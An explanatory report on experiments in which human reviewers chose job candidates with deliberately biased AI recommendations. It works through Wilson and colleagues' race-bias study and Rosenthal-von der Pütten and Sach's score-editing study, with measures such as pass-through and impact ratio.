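# Experiments on people who choose job candidates with biased AI recommendations

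## What is human review of AI candidate recommendations, and how do researchers test it?

In human review of AI candidate recommendations, software assesses job applicants and a person, the reviewer, can accept or change the result before it takes effect. The recommendation can be any mark, score or grade that indicates which candidates to prefer. The reviewer is a professional recruiter in some studies and a paid volunteer in others. A recommendation is biased if it favours a group, such as men or white applicants, whose members are no better qualified than the other applicants. Researchers test human review by showing reviewers biased recommendations and measuring how closely their final choices follow them.

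### The screening step

Most employers that use such software do so before a recruiter has spoken to any candidates. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Their tools scored CVs and written answers, graded candidates' performance in psychometric tests and behaviour games, and rated interview transcripts. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than 1,600 hours.

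The software typically gives each application a "fit" score, and a hiring manager looks at the scores on a dashboard and chooses who goes forward. Under the heading *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a manager whose screen shows every candidate as red, amber or green, with the candidate's answers attached. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as fully automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The ICO relied on employers' voluntary descriptions of their procedures and did not look at outcomes for applicants, so its evidence cannot show how often a biased score keeps someone from getting a job.

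Employers and regulators rely on human reviewers. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) says the usual arguments for human review include that a person can allow for circumstances the software ignores, answer for the decision, and give reasons that an applicant can challenge. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. European Union law requires human oversight of AI systems, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. Human review protects against bias only if the reviewer notices a skewed recommendation, or at least isn't influenced by it.

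### The standard experiment

It is hard to tell from ordinary hiring records whether that happens. If the software and the recruiters both favour one group, that group may have had stronger applicants that year, the recruiters may already have favoured it, or the software may have influenced them. Experimenters design their studies to rule out the first two explanations. They invent candidates with equal qualifications and vary only the details that signal race, nationality or gender. They write the AI recommendations themselves, so they know exactly how biased these are. Then they randomly assign reviewers to work with no AI, a neutral AI or a biased one, and compare the reviewers' choices.

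Wilson and colleagues matched candidates carefully on how qualified they appeared. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o write work histories for 16 occupations, asked 40 people to rate how qualified each one looked, and kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They then added names and memberships, for instance in a Black or Hispanic student association, to signal race. Each slate, the set of candidates a reviewer sees together for one job, held two white candidates, two candidates from one other group, and a fifth who plainly lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. Reviewers had four minutes to read and had to choose three people. A reviewer who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Over many slates, researchers can see whether reviewers favor one group.

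Every volunteer first screened a slate of candidates without AI, then screened three more with AI in random order. One of the three came with a neutral AI, which recommended one candidate from each group, and two came with a moderately or severely biased AI. The researchers randomly assigned which racial groups each volunteer compared, whether the jobs were high or low status, and whether the AI's bias ran with or against common American stereotypes. They told the volunteers only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made the work more efficient. Because the slate without AI always came first, practice or fatigue could explain part of any difference between it and the later slates. The comparison between neutral and biased AI avoids this problem because those slates came in random order.

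Other teams have given up some of this control to make their experiments more realistic. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) used real people as applicants. These were 528 Italians and Germans who, among other tasks, added up as many sums as they could in five minutes. The researchers trained two models for hiring and two for bank loans. In each pair, the "generic" model took gender and nationality into account and the "fair" model did not. Human resources and banking professionals were randomly assigned the generic model for their field, the fair one or no AI. Each then chose between two applicants twelve times. The human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, so a prejudiced choice could cost them money. But the applicants differed in age, education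 and income as well as in gender and nationality, so the researchers had to separate these influences statistically. They also gave the professionals a warning that few recruiters get from a vendor, telling them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) let 260 participants edit the scores from either a biased or an unbiased algorithm. No comparison group worked without an algorithm, but the edits show directly whether a reviewer tried to correct the scores, which a choice of candidates alone does not.

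### What a reviewer might do with a biased tool

Psychologists studied how people rely on machines long before anyone studied this in hiring. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Later research has produced three accounts of the human reviewer, each leading to a different prediction.

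Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach distinguish two kinds of error it produces, drawing on earlier work on automation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a recruiter never opens the file of a strong candidate whom the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice, for example by advancing a weak candidate because the score was high. If automation bias drives reviewers' choices, those choices should move towards the AI's, whichever group it favours. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

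Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) recounts that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still outperforms human judgement, perhaps because they expected too much of it at first and doubt that it can learn from mistakes. In other experiments, however, people followed identical advice more readily when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes that both reactions depend on context and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. This would suggest that professional recruiters resist algorithmic advice more than volunteers do.

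A reviewer who is averse to algorithms should be largely unaffected by a biased tool. This helps applicants only if the reviewer's own judgement is fair, because the reviewer falls back on it. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that a prejudiced reviewer who distrusts algorithms will also overrule a fair one. In the classic studies of aversion, people see the algorithm make a mistake. A hiring reviewer who handles only a few slates may never see one, because recommending either of two equally good candidates is defensible and the error exists only in the pattern across many slates.

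Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes about a group. The idea comes from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2023), which is about officials' decisions rather than recruitment. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not defer more to an algorithm's prediction than to a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. A second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, did not reproduce this pattern, possibly because a national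 scandal over discriminatory fraud checks shortly before had put officials on their guard.

Under selective adherence, reviewers in hiring would accept AI recommendations against a group they already think less of and correct recommendations that favor that group. Human review would then remove the less familiar biases and leave the familiar ones in place. An experiment that uses only stereotypical bias cannot distinguish selective adherence from automation bias, because reviewers would follow the AI in either case. To tell the two apart, some reviewers must see an AI whose bias runs opposite to the stereotype, as some of Wilson and colleagues' volunteers did.

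### Measuring influence

The simplest measure is the adherence rate, the share of decisions that agree with the AI recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) object that agreement alone does not show how the advice influenced people, because they might have made the same decision without it. Researchers can address this by having people decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. Most of the studies in the review used a procedure with more than one step. Wilson and colleagues and Gaudeul and colleagues instead showed the recommendation next to the candidates from the start, which is closer to a recruiter's dashboard. With this design, researchers have to measure influence by comparing reviewers' choices with and without the AI.

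The basic measure of the effect on applicants is the selection rate, which is the number of people in a group who go forward divided by the number who applied. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), which makes employers commission yearly bias audits of hiring software, gives the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply and 40 who get an interview, a rate of 40%. The impact ratio is the selection rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding the federal guidelines behind this rule, but experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, advised employers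 to keep checking for such gaps.

An impact ratio describes the outcome without saying where it came from. Pass-through addresses the source. It is the share of the gap between the AI's preference and people's unaided preference that appears in their assisted choices:

pass-through = (assisted rate − unaided rate) ÷ (AI rate − unaided rate)

All three rates are for the same group. Each could be, for instance, the percentage of slates in which the white candidate wins. A value of 0 means that the AI did not change the balance between groups, and 1 means that the assisted choices are as lopsided as the AI's. A negative value means that reviewers moved away from the AI's preference, and a value above 1 means that they favored the same group even more than the AI did.

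An invented example shows how much adherence and pass-through can differ. Two offices each fill 100 jobs, and every slate pairs one candidate from group A with one from group B. In 80 slates, the software rates one candidate as clearly better qualified and recommends that person, who is from group A in 40 slates and group B in the other 40. In the remaining 20, the candidates are equally qualified and the software always recommends the one from group A, so it recommends A in 60 of the 100 slates. Without the software, each office would choose A in 50.

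The first office judges qualifications the same way the software does and agrees with it in all 80 clear cases. In the 20 ties, it ignores the recommendation and splits its choices evenly, which by chance matches the software 10 times. The second office gives a lot of weight to how far candidates live from work, which the software does not use and which is unrelated to group, so it overrules the software in 40 of the clear cases, 20 in each direction. In the ties, it has no preference and follows the software's recommendation.

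| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | 90% | 60% |
| A chosen without AI | 50% | 50% |
| A recommended by the AI | 60% | 60% |
| A chosen with AI | 50% | 60% |
| Pass-through | 0 | 1 |
| Impact ratio (B to A) | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The bias had no effect in the first office, but the second office passed on all of it, with an impact ratio well under 0.8. An inspector who looked only at adherence would worry about the first office and might praise the second for its independence.

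Pass-through is unreliable when the AI's preference is close to what people would have chosen anyway, because the formula then divides by a number near zero and small fluctuations change the result greatly. An average over many reviewers can also hide that some copy the AI while others push back against it. Calculating pass-through requires an unaided condition. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment had none, so the number of edited scores has to be used instead.

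## Do people copy an AI's racial preferences when the candidates are equally qualified?

In the largest experiment on this question, people mostly copied the AI's racial preferences. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University had 528 volunteers choose candidates for interviews and analysed 1,526 of their choices. Without AI, or with an AI that treated the groups alike, the volunteers favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, the volunteers favoured it too, by nearly as wide a margin as the AI did. The study's best-known figure, 90%, measures something narrower than most accounts suggest, and the study's design made the AI easy to follow.

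### The jobs, the candidates and the volunteers

The researchers chose 16 occupations by pay. Eight were high-status jobs with average salaries between about $110,000 and $135,000, such as sales engineer, nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The other eight were low-status jobs paying $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper, home health aide, food preparer and usher. Americans tend to associate white people with high-status work, so an AI that favours white candidates fits the stereotype for a management job but goes against it for a cleaning job. Each volunteer saw only high-status or only low-status jobs, and compared white men with men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers left women out because earlier work had found larger gaps by race than by gender when AI screens résumés.

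The researchers took the names from a published dataset in which people had rated the race that each name suggests. White candidates had first names such as Brent and Todd, Black candidates Jamal and Leroy, Hispanic candidates Alejandro and Santiago, and Asian candidates Hong and Xin. Names alone are an uncertain signal of race, so each résumé also listed a post in a student organisation and membership of an ethnic club. For example, a Black candidate might be treasurer of a Black student union and belong to a Haitian American society. This made the race of non-white candidates hard to miss for volunteers who read the résumés. The white candidates' student organisations did not mention race in their titles, because a "white student union" might have made readers think of white supremacists.

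The evidence mostly supports the claim that the candidates were equally qualified. Raters who scored the work histories beforehand gave them an average of 3.95 out of 5. In 12 of the 16 occupations, ratings differed only slightly among the four histories that the researchers kept. The differences were moderate in three others and large in one, home health aide. Each history had only about five ratings, so the researchers could have missed other small differences.

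The team recruited US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The volunteers' average age was 39, and about 70% were white. Each received $8.65 for roughly 25 minutes of work, whichever candidates they chose.

### How the researchers set the AI's preferences

The volunteers saw simulated AI recommendations, with a green tick beside each candidate recommended for interview and a red cross beside the others. The unqualified fifth candidate never got a tick. The neutral AI ticked one white and one non-white candidate, while the severely biased AI ticked both qualified candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

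To give the moderately biased AI a realistic level of bias, the researchers measured the bias in three real language models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. These embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate how similar two texts are. A screening tool can use one to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan had already audited models this way in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) and found that Black men were disadvantaged in up to 100% of cases.

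The team repeated the procedure with the materials for the new experiment. They combined 64 work histories with every name on their lists and with varying memberships, which produced 16,384 résumés. They then had each model compare the résumés with several versions of each job description, took the 10% that matched best, and counted how many belonged to white candidates. If names and memberships made no difference, half would belong to white candidates. For high-status jobs, white men took 83.5% of these top places when compared with Black men, 76.5% with Asian men and 61% with Hispanic men. For low-status jobs, the corresponding figures were 83%, 69.5% and 77%. The averages were about 74% for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status ones. The moderately biased AI favoured white candidates at these rates for some volunteers, and non-white candidates at the same rates for others.

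Wilson and colleagues call a recommendation "congruent" or "incongruent" according to whether it fits a stereotype, but these labels can be confusing in the original results. For low-status jobs, their "congruent" severe AI favours non-white candidates, while their "congruent" moderate AI favours white ones because the real models favoured white men even as housekeepers and ushers. It is easier to describe each AI by the group it favoured.

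A three-to-one preference is much stronger than any that recent audits have found in chatbots. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to call back applicants whose profiles were identical except for the name. Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names, by 2.1 percentage points. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by 3 points at most.

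The contrast comes partly from the task. A model that gives a yes or no about one person at a time usually gives two identical applicants the same answer, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in 94% of pairs. When its answers differed, it favoured the white name 68% of the time. A ranking tool has to put one of the two first, so even a slight preference can give one group most of the top places.

There is also evidence of racial gaps in software that employers use. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. About 26% of the applications from Black candidates were for positions where the algorithms disadvantaged Black applicants enough to count as adverse impact under US employment law. The moderately biased AI is therefore a plausible screening tool, but a poor model of the chatbot a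 recruiter might use today. Several recent chatbots slightly favour Black applicants, so the conditions in which the AI favoured non-white candidates also have practical relevance.

### What the volunteers chose

Wilson and colleagues recorded which group had the majority on each slate, meaning two of the three places. They then used a regression model to estimate the chance of a white majority under each kind of AI recommendation, accounting for each person making several choices.

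For high-status jobs, the chance of people choosing a white candidate was 49.3% without AI. It rose to 75.0% when a moderately biased AI favoured white candidates and to 90.4% when a severely biased one did. When the AI favoured non-white candidates, it fell to 25.0% with moderate bias and 9.3% with severe bias. Results for low-status jobs were similar but slightly less extreme. The first two columns of percentages below come from the paper, with the AI's rates averaged over the three racial comparisons. The other three columns are new calculations from those figures, explained in the next part.

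| Jobs and AI recommendation | AI favours white candidates | White majority chosen | White share of places | Impact ratio | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-status jobs** | | | | | |
| No AI | – | 49.3% | 50% | 0.99 | – |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 0.98 | – |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 58% | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
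| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 42% | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 36% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| **Low-status jobs** | | | | | |
| No AI | – | 41.4% | 47% | 0.89 | – |
| Neutral | 50% | 53.7% | 51% | 0.95 | – |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 76.5% | 70.4% | 57% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 84.8% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 23.5% | 22.7% | 41% | 0.69 | 1.04 |
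| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0% | 13.8% | 38% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

In all four conditions with severely biased AI, the volunteers' choices differed significantly both from their choices without AI and from their choices with neutral AI.

The results for moderate bias are less certain. The volunteers' rates stayed within about six percentage points of the AI's, and Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, which they describe as very close adherence. But the study was small and its estimates were imprecise, so it could have missed a real difference. For high-status jobs, the fall from 48.8% with a neutral AI to 25.0% with an AI that moderately preferred non-white candidates just missed statistical significance. For low-status jobs, the rise from 53.7% to 70.4% was far from significant. The volunteers clearly moved in the AI's direction, but the data are not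 precise enough to establish that they matched it.

The table shows no sign of selective adherence. Volunteers did not follow the AI more closely when it favoured white candidates for high-status jobs or non-white candidates for low-status ones. For high-status jobs, pass-through under severe bias was 0.81 whether the AI favoured white or non-white candidates. For low-status jobs, it was slightly higher when the AI went against the stereotype (0.74) than when it matched it (0.67). The AI's influence also did not differ significantly between the comparisons with Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates. As a group, the volunteers moved towards whichever candidates the AI preferred, as automation bias predicts.

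The volunteers' even-handedness without AI is more surprising. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. The volunteers may have been more careful than an employer because they knew that researchers would see their choices and because the résumés made race so conspicuous. If a reviewer already favours one group, an AI that favours the same group can change their choices less, so the percentages in the table may not apply to them.

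### What the 90% figure counts

The 90% figure applies only to severe bias in recommendations for high-status jobs. It is also a percentage of majorities, and a majority here means two out of three people.

For every 100 slates for high-status jobs in which the severely biased AI favours white candidates, volunteers fill 300 places. They advance two white candidates and one non-white candidate in about 90 slates, and one white candidate and two non-white candidates in about 10. White candidates therefore get about 190 places, or 63%, compared with half without AI. Even if every volunteer chose a white majority, white candidates could get only 200 places, or 67%.

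The volunteers accept about 95% of the AI's recommendations of white candidates, but this share overstates the AI's influence. The AI recommends 200 white candidates in these 100 slates, and the volunteers advance about 190 of them. Volunteers who ignored the AI would still advance about 150, because three of the four qualified people on each slate go forward. Similarly, about 49 of the 100 slates would have had a white majority without any AI, and the AI added about 41.

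For applicants, the impact ratio is more informative. The 100 slates include 200 qualified candidates from each group. About 190 white candidates (95%) and 110 non-white candidates (55%) go forward. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.58, compared with 0.99 without AI. When the moderately biased AI favours white candidates, the ratio is 0.71. Both 0.58 and 0.71 are below the usual American warning sign of 0.8. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that this threshold comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence shows it identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. The moderate result for high-status jobs would just pass a threshold of 0.7.

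The ratio also depends on how many people go forward. In this experiment it could not fall below 0.5, because every volunteer who rejected the unqualified candidate had to advance at least one person from each group. If each slate had a single place and reviewers gave it to a white candidate 90.4% of the time, the ratio would be about 0.11. Nobody has shown that reviewers would follow the AI as closely in that situation, but if they did, the same behaviour could be much worse for applicants at a later stage of hiring, when only one person can get the job.

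Pass-through takes account of what the volunteers did without AI. For high-status jobs with severe bias towards white candidates, it is

(90.4 − 49.3) ÷ (100 − 49.3) = 0.81

so about four fifths of the gap between the AI's preference and the volunteers' own appeared in their choices. Across the four severe conditions, pass-through ranges from 0.67 to 0.81. With moderate bias it ranges from 0.83 to 1.06. The values slightly above 1 are well within the uncertainty of those estimates and are no sign that people exaggerated the AI's bias.

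Reports of the study have often lost these distinctions. A University of Washington news release stated that under severe bias, choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time", which reads like a count of accepted recommendations. HR Dive, a trade publication, repeated the figure and called the participants "human recruiters". Norton (2026) made both mistakes in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Norton also wrote that the AI had changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate, which the experiment did not measure. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, also misread the number, attributing the 90% to moderately biased AI. The highest figure for moderate bias was about 77%, in low-status jobs where the AI favoured non-white candidates.

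### Volunteers who thought little of the AI

After the experiment, the volunteers rated the quality of the AI recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. Just over half called the quality good, and 8% called it poor. About 15% said the recommendations had not been important. People who thought more highly of the recommendations tended to make more biased choices.

Thinking poorly of the AI did little to stop people from following its bias. Among volunteers who called its recommendations poor, the chance of choosing a white majority for a high-status job was about 45 percentage points lower when a severely biased AI favoured non-white candidates than when there was no AI. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only about 4 points on average when it matched the stereotype, but by about 49 when it went against it.

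Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is easier to recognise when it matches a familiar stereotype, so people who were already inclined to discount the AI did so. This is the reverse of selective adherence, in which people accept the stereotypical recommendation and question the unexpected one. The explanation is plausible, but the groups were very small. Eight per cent of 528 is about 42 people, split between two kinds of job and two directions of bias, which leaves around ten in each combination. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, there were about 20 in each. The ratings also came last, so some volunteers may have called the AI unimportant because they remembered disagreeing with it. That could help explain the 4-point shift, but not the 49-point shift, which came from people who denied relying on recommendations that had apparently changed their choices a great deal.

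Experience in hiring made no detectable difference. The researchers began with a statistical model that contained many possible influences and removed those that did little to improve its fit. They removed hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, stated beliefs about race and status, and scores on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link race with status. However, taking the test before choosing may have made the choices less stereotyped.

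This analysis was exploratory, and Wilson and colleagues note that their method is suited to finding promising variables rather than testing hypotheses. The question about experience was also broad. It asked about "hiring or managing employees", so a shift supervisor who once helped choose a colleague could give the same answer as someone who had spent years screening résumés. The result gives no reason to expect that a little experience protects people, but it is almost no evidence about professional recruiters.

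### How the design affects the result

The volunteers had to choose three of four equally good candidates, and their pay did not depend on whom they chose, so they lost nothing by following the AI. Its recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. In this respect the volunteers resembled the invented office that overruled its software in many clear cases but followed it whenever candidates were equal. The experiment does not test whether people would reject a stronger applicant because the AI preferred a weaker one, and the results of such a test could be much more reassuring.

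A racial preference between equally qualified candidates still matters. A company with thousands of applications for a hundred places will have many applicants whom a reviewer cannot easily rank, and a consistent preference among them can shut out a large part of one group even if no single choice looks wrong.

The selection rules also made a small amount of AI influence look large. Volunteers had to advance three people, so they could not choose equal numbers from each group. If someone accepted the two candidates ticked by a severely biased AI and chose the third entirely on merit, the result would always be a majority for the AI's preferred group. We therefore can't tell from a count of majorities whether someone used the AI as a starting point or gave up judging altogether.

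The slate without AI always came first, but this is less of a problem because the slates with a neutral AI can serve as the baseline instead. With that baseline, pass-through under severe bias still ranges from 0.67 to 0.81. Under moderate bias, the range becomes 0.73 to 1.06, because the volunteers chose a white majority for low-status jobs more often with a neutral AI than with none.

The researchers started with 2,300 choices and removed 345, or 15%, in which the volunteer had selected the unqualified candidate. This was a sensible check on attention, but it was less likely to catch careless volunteers who followed the AI. Someone who picked three of the five candidates at random would fail it 60% of the time, while someone who copied the AI's two recommendations without reading anything and picked the third candidate at random would fail only a third of the time. Some of the measured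 influence may therefore come from paid volunteers hurrying through the task rather than from people who considered the AI's recommendation and were persuaded by it. Busy recruiters hurry too, but they have more to lose from a bad choice.

The researchers excluded another 429 choices because of a mistake in the first wave, when the neutral and moderately biased AIs recommended candidates at the wrong rates. They kept that wave's choices made without AI or with the severely biased AI, since these did not differ significantly from later participants' choices. The neutral and moderate results therefore come from fewer people, which is one reason the moderate estimates are so imprecise. The team has published its data and code, so others can repeat the analysis without the first wave.

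In the severe conditions, the volunteers fell 9 to 15 points short of the AI, but they needn't have been resisting its bias. When an AI favours white candidates on every slate, each volunteer who chooses differently, for whatever reason, lowers the share of white candidates chosen, and nobody can raise it above 100%, whereas such departures partly cancel out when the AI favours white candidates on some slates and non-white candidates on others. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, interpreted the results differently, telling the University of Washington that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless these were obvious.

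A rough calculation assumes that the moderately biased AI ticked two people from the same group on every slate, so volunteers could not tell from any one slate whether its bias was moderate or severe. If they had followed those ticks as often as they followed the severely biased AI, they would have chosen a white majority about 69% of the time for high-status jobs where the AI leaned towards white candidates. The actual figure was 75%, but the estimates for the moderately biased AI are too imprecise for a six-point difference to mean much, so volunteers may have treated both AIs in the same way. Wilson and colleagues did not ask volunteers whether they had noticed a racial pattern in the recommendations, so the lower rate under moderate bias is weak evidence that anyone did.

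## Do reviewers notice that the AI is biased, and do they repair its scores?

In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's German experiment, most reviewers did not report noticing the AI's bias, and their corrections removed less than half of it. These reviewers could edit the AI's scores, unlike Wilson and colleagues' volunteers, who nearly copied the AI. Of the 130 reviewers who worked with a biased tool, 54 said afterwards that it had favoured German applicants. The tool had marked Turkish applicants down by 10 points, and the 130 as a group restored about 4 of them. Those who edited the scores most were no more likely to report a bias than those who edited them least.

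### The jobs, the scores and the final selection

The researchers invited people to test a hiring algorithm that had screened applicants for two jobs, a manager for AI and machine learning and a software developer. For each job, participants read a description based on real advertisements and then saw eight male candidates, each with a photo, a name, an age, a short career history and a score from 0 to 100 for how well he fitted the job. A slider showed the score, and participants could move it. Five of the men appeared to be German, two Turkish and one neither.

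Participants had enough information to check the scores. The applicants' degrees were of equal quality, so the only differences that mattered were how many of their earlier positions had been in IT and how senior these were. Each applicant had an equally qualified counterpart, whose history often differed only in wording, such as "deputy management" instead of "deputy manager". In the unbiased version, counterparts' scores were within 2 points of each other. In the biased version, each Turkish applicant scored 10 points less than his German counterpart. A careful participant could therefore find an error within a single slate by spotting two men with the same career and different scores, a clue that Wilson and colleagues' volunteers did not have.

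After participants finished with the sliders, they saw a holding page for three seconds while the software supposedly calculated the final selection, and then they saw two finalists. The researchers had fixed the finalists in advance, though participants believed their edits had influenced the result. In the biased version, the finalists never included a Turkish applicant. Participants could not replace a finalist. They could only say they were satisfied or pick one of nine things they wanted the algorithm to give more weight, such as previous experience, younger applicants or different backgrounds.

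Of the 260 participants, nearly four fifths had no experience in human resources and 61% had never been involved in hiring. Their average age was 31, and 46% were students. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach expect that experts would behave similarly, because discrimination persists in professional recruitment, but they did not test any experts. Participants were also invited to test an algorithm, which may have made them more critical than people who use their employer's established software every day.

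### How many people noticed

At the end of the experiment, the researchers directly asked participants whether the algorithm's decisions had been biased in favour of German applicants. In the biased group, 54 of 130 said yes, as did 15 of 130 in the unbiased group, where there was no such bias. If the same proportion of the biased group would have said yes even without the bias, only about a third of them recognised it.

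The true figure could be lower or higher. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach point out that some people may have claimed to notice a bias out of guilt or to make a good impression, and that others may have thought about it only when they read the question. But the question asked about bias in favour of Germans, and the researchers suspect that more people would have agreed if it had asked about bias against Turkish applicants. Because the question was so direct, the result is a poor guide to how many reviewers would object unprompted.

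Even people who see the results for each group don't always identify the one that is worst off. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with fairness scores for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They asked each person to choose a characteristic, such as gender or age, and name the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 people, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers (typically "gender" instead of "female"), and 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the tasks did better, but those who understood the fairness measures better did not. The dashboard made the worst score easy to find, so someone could name the right group without knowing what the score meant.

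### How much of the gap they repaired

Participants who had the biased tool changed each score by an average of 11.82 points, compared with 9.45 in the unbiased group. (The paper calls these figures sums over all eight applicants, but they must be averages, because the changes it reports for individual applicants are too large for them to be sums.) The difference is statistically significant but small. About four fifths of the editing in the biased group would probably have happened with an unbiased tool.

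These totals count increases and decreases alike, so they do not show whether the edits helped Turkish applicants. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also report the average change for each applicant, which is enough to calculate how much of the 10-point gap participants closed. The last column and the bottom row below are new calculations from their figures.

| Pair and job | German, unbiased tool | Turkish, unbiased tool | German, biased tool | Turkish, biased tool | Gap closed in response to bias |
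|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, manager | −3.71 | +0.79 | −6.42 | +4.72 | 6.64 |
| First pair, developer | −3.88 | −2.00 | −5.69 | +0.83 | 4.64 |
| Second pair, manager | −1.24 | −0.71 | −3.43 | +0.65 | 3.55 |
| Second pair, developer | +2.12 | +1.80 | −0.34 | +1.39 | 2.05 |
| **Average** | **−1.68** | **−0.03** | **−3.97** | **+1.90** | **4.22** |

In the first row, participants with the biased tool lowered the German applicant's score by 6.42 points and raised the Turkish applicant's by 4.72, which narrowed the gap by 11.14. Participants with the unbiased tool also moved the two scores in the Turkish applicant's favour, by 3.71 + 0.79 = 4.50 points. Those with the biased tool would presumably have done the same if it had been fair, so only the remaining 6.64 points count as a response to the bias. The average response over both pairs and both jobs is 4.22 points, or about two fifths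 of the planted gap.

The calculation depends on which applicants the researchers matched. According to the paper, each of the first two pairs consisted of a German and a Turkish applicant, which fits the order in its table (German, Turkish, German, Turkish). If the researchers instead matched each German with the other Turkish applicant, the figures for single pairs would change but the average would not. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error would be about 2 points either way if people's edits to different applicants were unrelated, but the paper does not report how closely they were related.

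Participants closed the gap slightly more by lowering the Germans' scores (2.3 points) than by raising the Turkish applicants' scores (1.9 points). They also cut the scores of the four applicants outside these pairs, none of them Turkish, by an average of 2.2 points more with the biased tool than with the unbiased one. Participants seem to have doubted the scores of everyone the tool had treated well, more than they looked for pairs with mismatched scores.

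Participants also repaired the scores unevenly. The Turkish applicants in the first pair clearly benefited, but score changes for those in the second pair did not differ significantly between the two versions of the tool. Judging by the largest edits, the first pair started with the highest scores, so participants may have checked the leading candidates more carefully.

Participants' edits closed two fifths of the gap in scores, but that does not mean Turkish applicants regained two fifths of the interviews they had lost. After the edits, the German applicant in a pair still led by about 4 points on average. If the applicant with the higher score gets the interview, a 4-point lead has the same effect as a 10-point lead. Some participants changed the scores much more than others, and some probably scored the two men equally or put the Turkish applicant ahead, but the published averages do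 not show how many did.

### Editing without noticing

The biased group was also less happy with the final selections. Each participant judged two selections, and the biased group was dissatisfied with 156 of 260, compared with 130 of 260 in the unbiased group. The paper's tables show that the increase came entirely from the manager job, where 83 people in the biased group were dissatisfied, compared with 50 in the unbiased group. For the software developer job, slightly fewer people were dissatisfied in the biased group (73) than in the unbiased group (80).

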